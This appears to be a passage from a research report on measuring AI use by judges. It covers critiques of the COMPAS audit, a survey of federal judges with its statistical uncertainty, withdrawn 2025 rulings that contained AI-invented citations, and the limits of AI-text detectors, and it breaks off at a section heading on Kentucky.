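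They then subtracted the estimated effect of age and tried to predict the rest of the score. Adding race barely improved the predictions, so they suspect that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, once age and criminal history are held constant. In ProPublica's regression, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after controlling for age, prior crimes and other factors. Rudin and colleagues attribute that result to an assumption that the score changes linearly with age. ProPublica's published model actually sorts people into three age bands, so the criticism is not quite right, but bands that wide could still make some of the effect of age look like an effect of race.

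The same data included a man with a history of cocaine trafficking and aggravated battery who received the lowest possible score. Rudin and colleagues thought such scores should be impossible unless someone had entered inputs incorrectly or omitted them. They could not find out which, and acknowledged that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their conjectures about the formula.

Access had not improved much a decade after the ruling. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017, which left the Wisconsin rules in place. In 2026, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi still describe the vendor's documentation as limited. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections still used COMPAS in fiscal year 2025 to assess people at intake, and the results influenced which programs they joined and how staff supervised them. The department's undated slide deck, *COMPAS*, lists "In/Out Decision Tool" among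 the things COMPAS is not.

### Three different audits

An audit of COMPAS could mean any of three investigations, and they require different records.

| What the audit examines | Question | Records required | Outside work on COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formula | Does the software compute the score as described, from correct inputs? | The formula itself, or inputs and scores for many people | Rudin and colleagues estimated the effect of age but could not confirm it |
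| Predictive accuracy | Do the predictions come true, and are the errors similar across groups? | Scores and later arrests | ProPublica measured error rates by race |
| Judges' use | Do judges decide differently because of the score? | Decisions made with the score and comparable ones made without it | Neither ProPublica nor Rudin and colleagues tested this |

The Broward scores alone could not have supported the audit of judges' use. Every defendant in the file had a score, so there was no comparison group whose judges had decided without one. Full disclosure of the formula would not have solved this problem. A county could publish every weight, show that the predictions come true equally often for every group, and still not know whether its judges read the report. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly point out that even a very accurate recommendation may have little effect if judges routinely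 disregard it.

Writers nevertheless treat evidence of COMPAS's accuracy as evidence of its influence on decisions. The 2025 article *Algorithmic fairness* repeats ProPublica's finding that COMPAS more often mislabeled white reoffenders as low risk, and infers that more white reoffenders therefore received lighter sentences or parole. ProPublica had discarded the parole and probation assessments and tested scores against later arrests, not sentences. The inference holds only if judges and parole boards followed the scores, which nobody had measured in Broward County.

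The available data may help explain why accuracy received so much more attention than judges' use of the scores. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues) reports that researchers commonly use ProPublica's dataset as a benchmark for new fairness methods, often without accounting for the complexities of criminal justice. Anyone can download the scores and rearrest records and test another algorithm on them. To study judges, a researcher needs a court's cooperation, or at least records of decisions from before and after it adopted a tool.

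## Asking judges whether they use AI: the survey of US federal judges

ProPublica could test COMPAS because a Florida county held a score for every defendant it assessed. Federal case files normally contain no similar record of generative AI use, so researchers have to ask judges to find out how many use it. In December 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues asked a random sample of federal judges whether they did (*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, 2026).

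### Who answered, and which tools they use

The researchers listed 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals court judges, leaving out those on senior status, a form of semi-retirement in which many still hear cases. They randomly selected about 29% of each type (stratified sampling) to keep the mix of judges in the sample close to the mix on the bench. They emailed a five-minute questionnaire to 502 judges, and 112 (22.3%) responded.

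The first question named 12 products and asked how often the judge used each one at work. The researchers classified each judge by the tool they used most often. LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026) reports that 5.4% used AI daily and 17% weekly, which works out to six and 19 judges. Another 22 used it monthly, 22 rarely and 43 never. In total, 69 respondents (61.6%) used AI, almost a third of them only rarely.

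The table shows the number of judges who reported using each of the six most common tools. A judge may appear in several rows.

| Tool | Daily or weekly | Monthly | Rarely | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw's AI research features | 15 | 13 | 15 | 43 |
| ChatGPT | 5 | 8 | 19 | 32 |
| CoCounsel | 9 | 8 | 6 | 23 |
| Copilot | 3 | 2 | 12 | 17 |
| Gemini | 3 | 4 | 10 | 17 |
| Lexis+ AI or Protégé | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |

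Lawyers and judges already use the Westlaw and Lexis databases to find cases. CoCounsel is an AI legal assistant from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. ChatGPT has more users than CoCounsel, but most ChatGPT users rarely open it.

### From using a tool to drafting a ruling

Of the 110 judges who answered a later question about what they use AI for, 30.0% named legal research, the most common use, and 15.5% named reviewing documents. Two judges (1.8%) said they use AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions, and three said they use it to edit them. Eight said they use it to draft letters, emails and other documents that don't go into a case file.

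The 61.6% is therefore very weak evidence about who writes rulings, because it counts any judge who has even once asked Westlaw's assistant for a starting point on an unfamiliar statute. The news article *Judges increasingly using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (2026) attributes the claim in its headline to the Northwestern study, but a single survey can't show an increase, and only two respondents said they drafted filed documents with AI.

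Five judges said they use AI to "inform decisions" and two to "make decisions". These answers are the closest the questionnaire comes to measuring reliance, but they don't show whether any ruling came out differently. A judge who ticked only "legal research" may have relied on AI more, if the tool found a precedent that changed the result. The researchers' broader "decision making" category covers 12 judges, or 10.9%, but at least five of them are included only because they use AI to prepare questions for a hearing.

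The number of AI users depends on which survey question is counted. On the question about tasks, 56 of the 110 judges chose "I don't use AI in my work", which would put users at 49%. But 15 of those 56 had reported using at least one of the 12 tools: seven rarely, five monthly and three weekly. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that these judges overlooked something or use AI so little that they discounted it. That explanation is weak for the three weekly users, who may not think of a feature inside a research database as AI.

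### What judges allow in chambers

The survey also covered AI use by law clerks and other staff. Of 108 judges, 45% said nobody else in their chambers uses AI, and 39.8% said others use it for legal research. In their chambers, 7.4% of the judges permit and encourage AI, 25.9% permit it, 17.6% discourage it without a formal ban, 20.4% formally prohibit it, 24.1% have no official policy, and the rest have no staff.

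The judges' comments show that these labels don't reliably distinguish strict chambers from lenient ones. One judge who "permits and encourages" AI forbids using it to generate the content of orders or opinions. Another who "formally prohibits" it lets clerks use Westlaw's AI for legal research. A clerk could therefore do the same research in both chambers, even though their policies are at opposite ends of the scale.

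Some 45% of the judges said court administrators had offered no AI training, and another 16% weren't sure. When courts did offer training, about three in four judges attended. State courts may be no further along. According to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026), the National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that advises state courts, knew of no state system that required AI training for judges.

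### What 112 answers can support

Jaitley and colleagues put the margin of error at 9 percentage points for an answer that half the judges choose. For 61.6%, the same formula gives 8.7 points:

1.96 × √(0.616 × 0.384 / 112) × √((1,738 − 112) / (1,738 − 1)) ≈ 0.087

The first square root measures how much a share varies between random samples of 112. The second shrinks the margin slightly because 112 is a noticeable fraction of 1,738. The resulting range is about 53% to 70%, so a majority of federal judges would seem to have used AI.

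This formula treats the 112 respondents as a random sample of federal judges. The researchers did choose the 502 judges at random, but the 112 chose to respond and the other 390 did not. The share of the 502 who use AI could therefore be anywhere from 13.7% (69/502), if none of the 390 do, to 91.4% (459/502), if all of them do. Statisticians call these worst-case bounds, and narrowing them requires an assumption about the judges who did not respond. The table shows how much the estimate depends on that assumption.

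| Share of the 390 silent judges who use AI | Share of all 502 who use AI |
|---|---|
| 0% | 13.7% |
| 30.8% (half the respondents' rate) | 37.7% |
| 46.7% | 50.0% |
| 61.6% (the respondents' rate) | 61.6% |
| 100% | 91.4% |

The middle rows are plausible, though the extremes are hard to believe. Most of the sampled judges have used AI only if at least 47% of those who didn't respond have. A 15-point gap between people who answer a survey about AI and people who ignore it would not be surprising. Four of the 112 responses were emails saying only that the judge doesn't use AI for work, and other non-users may not have bothered to reply. But judges who use AI and would rather not discuss it also had a reason not to respond.

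The uneven response rates across types of judge are a smaller problem. Bankruptcy judges responded at 33.7%, district judges at 23.6%, magistrate judges at 18.1% and appeals judges at 11.8%. Weighting each type by its share of the bench raises the estimate from 61.6% to about 63%. But that rise comes from the six appeals judges who responded, all of whom reported using a tool, and six is too few to draw conclusions about all 177. Without the appeals judges, the weighted estimate is 59%. Weighting also can't correct for differences between judges of the same type who answered and those who didn't.

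The drafting figure is also imprecise. Two out of 110 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2% to 6.4%. Even if the judges who did not respond were just like those who did, that would be anywhere from four to about 110 judges nationwide.

Press accounts tended to omit that the survey's figures cover only the judges who responded. Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026) reported that over 60% of federal judges had used an AI tool. Northwestern University's own release, *Federal judges report broad adoption of AI tools* (2026), limits the figure to respondents.

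### Why the answers themselves may be wrong

A higher response rate would not fix mistakes in the answers. Judges may not know what their clerks do, and several said so in their comments. One described a clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases cited in the AI's memo were fake. The judge did not know which tool the clerk had used, and knew about the episode only because the clerk had mentioned it. Clerks who use AI against the rules have good reason not to mention it, since at least one judge wrote that anyone caught would probably lose their job.

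Judges may also use AI without noticing it, or disagree about what counts as AI. The researchers deliberately gave no definition, and one respondent asked whether text prediction counted. Another judge reported using no AI tools but receives research findings from a spouse who uses one, which would count as use if the term includes receiving a tool's output.

Some judges may also not have answered candidly. The questionnaire promised confidentiality, and only the Northwestern researchers could see the raw responses. But it was not anonymous, because it required an email address, and co-author Xavier Rodriguez is a federal judge. It also went out soon after judges had drawn public criticism for AI errors in their rulings. One respondent wrote that they would seriously consider resigning if they published an opinion with invented citations. A judge who feels that way might hesitate to select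 "draft documents filed in cases" on a form that asks for their email address. Other judges might overstate their use of AI to appear modern, as Jaitley and colleagues point out.

### Two ways to protect an honest answer

Researchers can ask a sensitive question without learning any individual's answer. In a *list experiment*, they split respondents into two groups at random and ask each person only how many statements on a list are true of them. Suppose 200 judges get four harmless statements, such as "I wrote an opinion on a weekend last month", and another 200 get the same four plus "I used generative AI to draft part of a filed order". A judge in the second group who answers "three" doesn't reveal whether the AI statement is one of the three. If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.2, the difference of 0.1 means that the AI statement is true of about 10% of judges.

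The method assumes that the fifth statement doesn't change how people count the other four. It also doesn't protect a judge for whom all five are true, since answering "five" reveals that every statement applies. Its main drawback here is noise. If individual counts have a standard deviation of about 1, the 10% estimate in this example has a margin of error of about 20 points. Cutting that to 5 points would take about 6,100 respondents, but the whole population in the federal survey is 1,738 judges.

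*Randomized response* needs fewer people. Each judge privately rolls a die before answering "Have you used generative AI to draft part of a filed order?" Someone who rolls a one says yes regardless, someone who rolls a six says no regardless, and everyone else tells the truth. If p is the true share, then:

Share answering yes = 1/6 + (4/6) × p

Suppose 60 of 300 judges say yes. The die alone should produce about 50 of those. The other 10 come from the roughly 200 judges who answered truthfully, so p is about 5%. Almost four in five of the judges who said yes have never drafted an order with AI, so a yes reveals little about any individual judge. The margin of error is about 7 points, compared with 2.5 points if everyone answered a direct question honestly.

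A judge still has to trust the procedure and follow it. Neither method helps with non-response, or with a judge who doesn't know what a clerk did. Because there are so few federal judges to ask, a direct question in a truly anonymous survey would probably be a better first step than either method.

### Surveys of other courts

The UK already has a survey like that, though not about AI. According to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Judicial Attitude Survey 2024* (2025), 94% of salaried judges and 55% of fee-paid (part-time) judges completed an anonymous questionnaire run by University College London. So few salaried judges failed to respond that their answers could change the result only slightly. If 61.6% of the salaried judges who responded had said they used AI, the share among all salaried judges would be between 58% and 64%.

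In the Northern Ireland part of the *2024 UK Judicial Attitude Survey* (Thomas, 2025), 71 of 78 salaried judges responded after the Lady Chief Justice personally invited them, but only 28% of fee-paid tribunal members, lay magistrates and similar office holders did. Thomas notes that internal workplace surveys usually get response rates of 25% to 33%, so the US federal response was only a little below normal. Her chapter on digital working covers equipment, internet access and remote hearings, but gives no results on AI. Adding an AI question to this survey would probably produce a better estimate than any new survey on AI alone, which would again attract people with strong views about it.

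The National Center for State Courts surveys US state courts with the Thomson Reuters Institute, the research arm of the company that sells Westlaw and CoCounsel. Their survey *Staffing, Operations and Technology* (2025) drew 443 responses from judges and other court professionals. Of these, 17% said their court was using generative AI, according to LawNext's *U.S. state courts cautiously approach AI despite efficiency promises and staffing crises* (2025). Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026) reported that an "overwhelming majority" of 116 respondents already used AI in their work.

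The 17% is about what a court does, while the overwhelming majority is about what individuals do, so the gap between them is not a safe measure of growth in use. The 2026 survey also asked about courts, and just over 10% of respondents said theirs had integrated AI into its operations or workflows. That figure is lower than the 17%, but it is not safe evidence that use fell. The wording changed between the surveys, and the second had about a quarter as many respondents. The 2026 report also gives no response rate, so nobody can calculate bounds like those possible for the federal survey.

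The 2026 state results differ from the federal ones in two ways. State court professionals mostly used public platforms such as ChatGPT, while federal judges preferred legal research products. The most common use in the state courts was drafting and editing documents. This doesn't show that state judges draft more orders with AI than federal judges do, because the state respondents included administrators, court clerks and IT staff, whose documents are often not rulings. About half of the state judges and law clerks used AI for legal research.

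One state judge who had lost a clerk to funding cuts told the Institute about using AI tools to transcribe hearings and compare them with case law and statutes. This answer reveals more than a checked box on a survey would, because it describes a judge giving AI tools work that a person used to do. It doesn't show what the judge would have decided with the clerk's help or with no help.

The National Center for State Courts' undated *Judicial use of generative AI* is based on interviews the same partnership held with 13 judges in 10 states in October and November 2025. The interviewers chose judges they had identified as early adopters, so the fact that all 13 were using generative AI doesn't show how common it is. According to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*, several judges compared the software to an intern and said they give it only questions whose answers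 they already broadly know. If that is accurate, the tool should seldom change their decisions, though this is the judges' own account of their habits, and a judge who broadly knows the answer may still change position on a detail that decides the case.

### What contracts and vendors add

Contracts and company announcements identify products that a survey might not ask about. The federal questionnaire listed 12 products, but Learned Hand was not among them. The omission probably made little difference to the federal results, because the company's customers are mainly state courts. A survey of state judges with the same list would miss Learned Hand unless respondents wrote the name in, and only four federal judges wrote anything in the space for other tools.

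The founder claims users in ten state court systems but gives no number of judges who use the software, and the Los Angeles pilot involved only six. A company looking for customers also has an incentive to overstate its reach.

A company's being named as a supplier of AI tools to the federal courts doesn't establish that judges use them. *Judges increasingly using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* names LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters as suppliers. Yet one judge in the federal survey wanted to use the AI features in Lexis or Westlaw and said this was "not yet allowed". Another called the judiciary's approved tools "basically nil" but used the ones in Westlaw anyway, and a third permitted CoCounsel in chambers. These differences may arise partly because each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own AI policy, as Rodriguez told Law360. A contract therefore establishes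 at most that some judges could have used a product, not that the product changed a ruling.

Purchasing records also omit tools that courts never bought. ChatGPT was the second most common tool in the federal survey, and a judge can use it without asking the court. The same gap exists in England and Wales, where the Nuffield Foundation's *Artificial intelligence & justice* (2026) describes judges' informal use as outside any pilot or design process.

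## What published rulings give away: withdrawn opinions and AI-text detection

A judge can use ChatGPT without leaving a contract or purchasing record, but the ruling is usually public, and its text can suggest AI use in two ways. It may contain the kind of false material that language models often invent, such as a quotation that doesn't appear in the cited case, or its wording may resemble a model's closely enough for detection software to flag it.

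### Two rulings from the summer of 2025

On June 30, 2025, Judge Julien Neals of the federal court in New Jersey refused to dismiss a securities lawsuit involving CorMedix. Three weeks later the defendants' lawyers wrote to him about errors in his opinion. According to a letter Grassley (2025) later sent the judge, the opinion attributed to the defendants statements they said they had never made, credited quotations to decisions that don't contain them, and misstated the outcomes of cited cases. Neals withdrew the opinion. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* (2025) reports that he again declined to dismiss the case in a corrected version in August.

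On July 20, Judge Henry Wingate of the federal court in southern Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order that stopped state officials from enforcing a ban on diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public schools and universities. The order named plaintiffs and defendants who weren't in the case, misquoted the state law, and referred to declarations by four people who appear nowhere in the case (Grassley, 2025, second letter). The state's lawyers asked for a correction, and Wingate replaced the order on July 23. On August 1 he called the mistakes "clerical".

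For months, neither judge publicly acknowledged the cause, according to The Washington Times (2025), although a reporter had heard from Neals's office that a "temporary assistant" had used AI. The judges gave their explanations only after Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to them on October 6.

Neals replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and against chambers and law school policy. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the docket. Reuters' *2 federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025) reported that both judges said the rulings had gone out without their chambers' usual review. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* says Neals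 has since banned clerks and interns from using AI to draft opinions or orders. Wingate now has a second clerk check every draft, and staff must attach a printout of every case it cites.

The intern used AI for research, the most common use in the survey of federal judges, and the clerk used it for drafting, which only two of 110 judges reported. The New Jersey intern hadn't disclosed using it, so Neals could not have reported it in a survey.

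### The originals, and a correction that was also wrong

Grassley asked the judges to put the original rulings back on the docket. Wingate refused, saying he didn't want anyone, including people without lawyers, to cite a flawed draft. The court clerk's office keeps a copy of his original ruling, and another copy is an exhibit to a later motion. The Washington Times reports that the clerk's office in Neals's court also still has his original.

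The corrected versions now appear in the usual place on the official docket, so anyone who downloads published rulings today to study AI use could easily miss the two documents with the clearest evidence of it.

Wingate's corrected order still cited a case that doesn't exist. This came out only at oral argument before the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, according to the passages of the court's opinion in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026). Vance and Bose's *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban* (2026) dates the argument to August 31, 2026, so the citation had stood for 13 months, in an order that the state's lawyers had already searched for errors once. By then Wingate had also incorporated the order into a longer-lasting injunction. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction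 on October 22 and sent the case to a different judge.

Wingate wrote that the errors did not affect his core legal reasoning or the judgment. His claim has some support, because he reached the same result after removing the false statements, as Neals did. But each judge was reconsidering a ruling he had already signed, which gave him a reason to stand by the outcome. Neither reconsideration shows what the judge would have decided if he had never seen the AI-assisted draft.

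The appeals judges were not persuaded. In the passages quoted in Legal 500's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026), they object that Wingate never explained why the order still stood after he cut the false evidence. That criticizes his reasons but doesn't settle what caused his decision. They also seem unsure whose reasoning they were reviewing, since they blame the district court "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent" for misusing the law. As in *Loomis*, the main evidence that the tool made no difference is the judge's own statement, made while defending his ruling.

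### What a count of errors leaves out

Other courts have had similar episodes. An Oklahoma state judge told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research and that an order he drafted cited two nonexistent cases, according to Dechert. A Georgia state appeals court overturned an order that it said contained at least one "hallucinated" reference (Elletson, *Appeals Panel Flags AI Concerns As It Reverses Lower Court*, 2026). The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of such errors in court documents, mostly by lawyers and litigants. By June 2026 it had reached 1,600 examples from 35 countries, though The Straits Times cautions that it is crowd-sourced and can't be a definitive list (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026).

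A count of known errors is a poor guide to how many judges use AI, because a ruling is counted only if it contains an error that staff miss, a lawyer notices and the judge attributes to AI. In a hypothetical court that issues 1,000 rulings with AI help, 50 drafts contain an invented citation. Staff catch 40 of them, lawyers notice five of the remaining ten, and judges acknowledge AI in two of those five. The public count is therefore two, or 0.2% of the AI-assisted rulings. A court with only 100 such rulings and less careful checking could also have a count of two. Errors can also take a long time to surface. Wingate's second phantom citation shows that even an order under close scrutiny can keep an error for more than a year.

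Lists of errors in published rulings miss judges who use AI and catch its mistakes. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in San Diego, uses AI for work ranging from routine tasks to first drafts of orders. Judge Xavier Rodriguez in Texas uses it to build chronologies before case conferences. As an experiment, he also wrote a 130-page set of findings himself, released it, and then had an AI tool draft findings for comparison. Outsiders know about these uses because the two judges talk about them.

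Errors can also wrongly suggest AI use, since people misquoted cases and mixed up names long before ChatGPT. Wingate's letter twice gives the docket number as 21-cv-417, although its first page correctly gives 25-cv-417. That is most likely a typing slip, but invented declarations attributed to four people are much harder to explain that way, so the kind of error matters more than the number.

In February 2026, a Fifth Circuit judge suggested in a footnote that District Judge Rodriguez might have misused AI in deciding an election case. In *5th Circuit Footnote Insinuates Dist. Court Judge Rodriguez Improperly Used AI*, Zeller argues that the article the appellate judge cited did not support this. If Zeller is right, Rodriguez's openness about using AI led to an unsupported accusation that a more secretive judge would have avoided.

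### How a detector scores one document

Detection software analyzes wording instead of errors, so in principle it can find AI text that is entirely accurate. Pangram, a commercial detector used in several of the studies below, divides a document into passages called windows and classifies each one as human or AI. It then reports the fraction of the document classified as AI (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026, *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*). If an opinion has 40 windows of equal length and the software flags 12, the result is 30%. This is the share of the text that the software classified as AI, not the probability that the judge used AI.

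The classifier learns from examples of human and AI writing. Pangram keeps its model private, but Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, built one whose decisions people can inspect. They took 1,400 British parliamentary statements from 2014 to 2020, before chatbots were widely available, and had a language model summarize each one. Language models then wrote full statements from the summaries. Because the human and AI texts covered the same subjects, the classifier had to learn differences in wording rather than topic. The researchers did the same with Swedish parliamentary motions. They set aside texts from 2021 and most of 2022 to measure how often the classifier wrongly flagged human writing.

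An AI-text classifier's *false-positive rate* is the share of human-written documents it flags as AI-written, and its *detection rate* is the share of AI-written documents it flags. Editing mainly risks lowering the detection rate. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites a study in which paraphrasing cut detection from 70.3% to 4.6%, and other research in which accuracy fell on documents that mix human and machine writing. A draft that a clerk generates with AI and a judge then reworks is one such mixed document.

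### From flagged documents to a true share

Both mistakes distort a count of flagged documents, but researchers can correct for them if they know the two rates. The flagged documents include the AI documents that the detector catches and the human documents that it flags by mistake:

Flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true share gives:

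True share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector with a 2% false-positive rate and an 80% detection rate flags 60 of 1,000 opinions, or 6%. The true share is (0.06 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 5.1%. The raw 6% is close to this because the false positives and missed cases partly offset each other. Of the 51 opinions that contain AI text, the detector catches 41 and misses ten. It also flags 19 of the 949 that contain none. Almost a third of the flagged opinions would therefore be false positives, even though the raw rate is close to the true share.

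The table keeps the flagged share at 6% and changes the two rates.

| False-positive rate | Detection rate | Estimated true share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80% | 7.4% |
| 2% | 80% | 5.1% |
| 2% | 40% | 10.5% |
| 6% | 80% | 0% |

Every flag in the last row could be a mistake. When so few documents are flagged, an error of a few percentage points in the false-positive rate can account for the whole finding, and an error in the detection rate can double it.

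A second approach estimates the AI-written share of a whole collection without classifying individual documents. Suppose the word "underscores" appears in 2% of paragraphs in opinions from before ChatGPT and in 10% of paragraphs that a model writes in the same style. If it appears in 3.2% of paragraphs in new opinions, a mix of 85% human and 15% AI paragraphs would explain the increase, since 0.85 × 2% + 0.15 × 10% = 3.2%.

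A *mixture model* does this for many words at once. If P(x) is the probability that a person would write passage x, Q(x) is the probability that a model would, and α is the AI share, then the probability of seeing x in the collection is:

(1 − α) × P(x) + α × Q(x)

The software tries different values of α and keeps the one that makes the whole collection most probable. Liang and colleagues, whose work Atkinson and O'Bryan cite, have studied AI-altered text this way in collections of peer reviews and scientific papers. The method is useful for courts because it yields a rate without accusing any individual. But wording also changes for other reasons, and the model could count those changes as AI use. New judges join the bench, the mix of cases shifts, and people who read a lot of AI text may start to write like it.

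### What detectors have found in court filings

The most detailed application of AI-text detection to US federal courts concerns litigants, not judges. For *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) randomly drew 200 civil complaints (the documents that start lawsuits) for each year from 2019 to 2026, 1,600 in total, from a public archive of federal filings. They removed the header that the court's filing system adds, ran each complaint through Pangram, and counted it as flagged if the software found any sign of AI text.

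| Years | Complaints | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | 800 | 0.1% (one complaint) |
| 2023 | 200 | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 200 | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 200 | 10.5% |
| Early 2026 | 200 | 18.0% |

The first row is the most useful part of the design because it gives a false-positive rate for this kind of document. Almost nobody could have written a complaint with a chatbot before the end of 2022, so the single flag in that row is probably a mistake. With 800 complaints, the true rate is unlikely to be above about 0.7%. This largely answers one of Georgetown Law's objections, that the accuracy benchmark behind the study did not include legal text. The answer is incomplete because people without lawyers filed a growing share of federal cases after 2022, and a detector might make more mistakes on their writing.

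The older complaints contain no AI text, however, so they can't be used to measure the detection rate. For that rate, Shah and Levy rely on a benchmark by Jabarian and Imas (2025), in which Pangram missed between 0.5% and 3.8% of AI texts. With those figures, the correction barely changes the 2026 result, which stays between 18% and 19%. If the detector caught only half of AI-assisted complaints, the true share would be about 36%. The 4.6% detection rate that Georgetown Law cites can't apply here, because it would put the true share at about 400%.

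AI detectors may be less accurate on court documents than on the benchmark. Researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) studied complaints in four state courts and found that one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same 2026 filings from Santa Clara County, depending on its settings. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* also reports that Pangram and another detector either failed to recognize AI use in filings with known hallucinations or needed extensive tuning. The researchers used these filings, which came from Charlotin's database, as confirmed examples of AI use. They calibrated their estimates by counting the new complaints that resembled these examples more than they resembled complaints from before ChatGPT. They found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 Santa Clara complaints.

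Hallucination cases provide text that is certainly AI-generated, but they select for careless users. Someone who files an invented case without looking it up probably didn't edit much of the prose either. A detector tuned on such filings could miss an AI draft that a law clerk had heavily revised.

### Judges' own writing

None of these percentages can be carried over to judges. Lawyers and litigants write complaints, while judges and their staff have different tools, training and reasons to hide or avoid AI. The rate among judges can't be assumed to be close to zero either. Shah and Levy state that judiciary guidance prohibits judges from drafting opinions with AI, but the court system's administrative office described its 2025 interim guidance to Grassley as allowing "the use of and experimentation with AI tools".

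Research on other officials' writing is a closer comparison. Suvanto and colleagues found a steady increase in AI text in both the British and Swedish parliaments from 2022 onward. Atkinson and O'Bryan, whose study received a grant from Pangram, examined about 3,000 government documents from the US and China. In their US sources, the average fraction flagged as AI rose from almost nothing in 2021 to 5% in early 2026, with a confidence interval of 1% to 11%. It reached 10% in an Army journal, but AI-related documents in the *Federal Register*, where US agencies publish rules and notices, showed no signal of AI text.

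Atkinson and O'Bryan also cite a March 2026 post on X by J.-S. Denain of the research organization Epoch AI, about adding federal court opinions from CourtListener, a free legal archive, to the types of document he was examining. To estimate the rate of AI text in judges' opinions, such an analysis would have to report how often the detector flags opinions from before 2022 and how often it flags AI text in opinions. Researchers could measure the second with the parliamentary method. They would have a model rewrite old opinions from summaries, ask former law clerks to edit some of the results as they would a real draft, and count how many the detector still flagged.

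### An Oklahoma opinion flagged at 48%

In May 2026, a federal magistrate judge in eastern Oklahoma issued an opinion in *Muscogee (Creek) Nation v. City of Henryetta*. One AI-text detector flagged 48% of it. In *A federal court opinion that was about half AI-composed*, posted on X, Golub (2026) presented the result as a fact about who had written the opinion. The court does not appear to have publicly confirmed or denied the claim.

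This flag is some evidence of AI-generated text, but not proof. If a detector made its mistakes at random, it might wrongly flag one or two windows in a long opinion but would almost never flag half of them. Mistakes within a single document probably aren't random, though, because a judge whose formal, repetitive style resembles a model's could set off the detector throughout the opinion.

Golub credits an account called @fedjudges for the tip about this opinion, and how surprising the result is also depends on how many opinions anyone checked before this one. Suppose someone runs 5,000 opinions through a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.2% and posts the most striking results. About ten opinions would be flagged even if no judge had used AI, and readers would see those ten without the other 4,990.

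Researchers can run two checks without the court's cooperation. First, they can run the same version of the detector on opinions that this magistrate judge wrote before ChatGPT. If it flags those as well, the 48% reflects the judge's style more than AI use. Second, they can compare the flagged passages with the filings in the case, since lawyers may have written them. If the detector doesn't flag the older opinions and the passages don't match the filings, AI drafting or editing in chambers becomes the most likely explanation, though only the judge or staff could confirm it.

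### From AI text to a changed decision

Even an admission that AI wrote half of an opinion would not show that the judge relied on AI to decide the case, because an opinion's wording and the decision behind it can come from different people at different times. Lawyers often submit proposed orders, and a judge who signs one adopts its wording, including any text the lawyer got from a chatbot. Law clerks write many first drafts. Some people use AI only to tidy sentences they have already written.

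| What happened | Would a detector flag the ruling? | Did AI output change the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| The judge decides, then has AI write up the reasons | Probably | No |
| A clerk uses AI to polish a finished draft | Possibly | No |
| The judge signs a proposed order that a lawyer wrote with AI | Probably | Possibly, without the judge knowing |
| An AI draft persuades an undecided judge | Probably, unless someone rewrites it | Yes |
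| An AI research answer changes the judge's mind, and the judge writes every word | No | Yes |

The detector is most misleading in the first and last rows, where its result is the opposite of the right answer about reliance. It would make a court look heavily dependent on AI if the judges decided cases alone and then dictated their reasons to a chatbot. It would find no sign of AI in a court whose judges asked a chatbot who should win and then wrote the opinions in their own words.

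The New Jersey case may belong near the bottom of the table. The intern used ChatGPT for legal research, so a human could have written most of the opinion, and a detector might not have flagged it. The defendants' lawyers caught the errors because they knew what their clients had said and checked what the cited cases held. Neither their letter nor a detector could show how Neals would have ruled with accurate research from the start.

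Draft histories would help more than either. If chambers kept dated versions, an investigator could see whether the judge had decided the result before the AI text was added, and whether the result changed afterward. Wingate's letter describes an early draft and the review that should have followed it, but the public has only the order issued by mistake and the one that replaced it three days later.

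## Measuring reliance from court records: Kentucky, Virginia and bail overrides

A single ruling gives researchers nothing to compare it with, but risk scores are easier to study because a court that uses them makes thousands of short, similar decisions. Researchers can't tell from the records what a judge would have done in a particular case without the score, but they can estimate how decisions changed on average. Some compare decisions from before and after a rule change, and others compare defendants just on either side of a cutoff. A third design compares judges who were randomly assigned similar cases, to test whether judges tend to be right when they overrule the tool. All three designs have produced evidence only about risk scores, so the results below don't apply to generative AI.

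### Kentucky before and after June 2011

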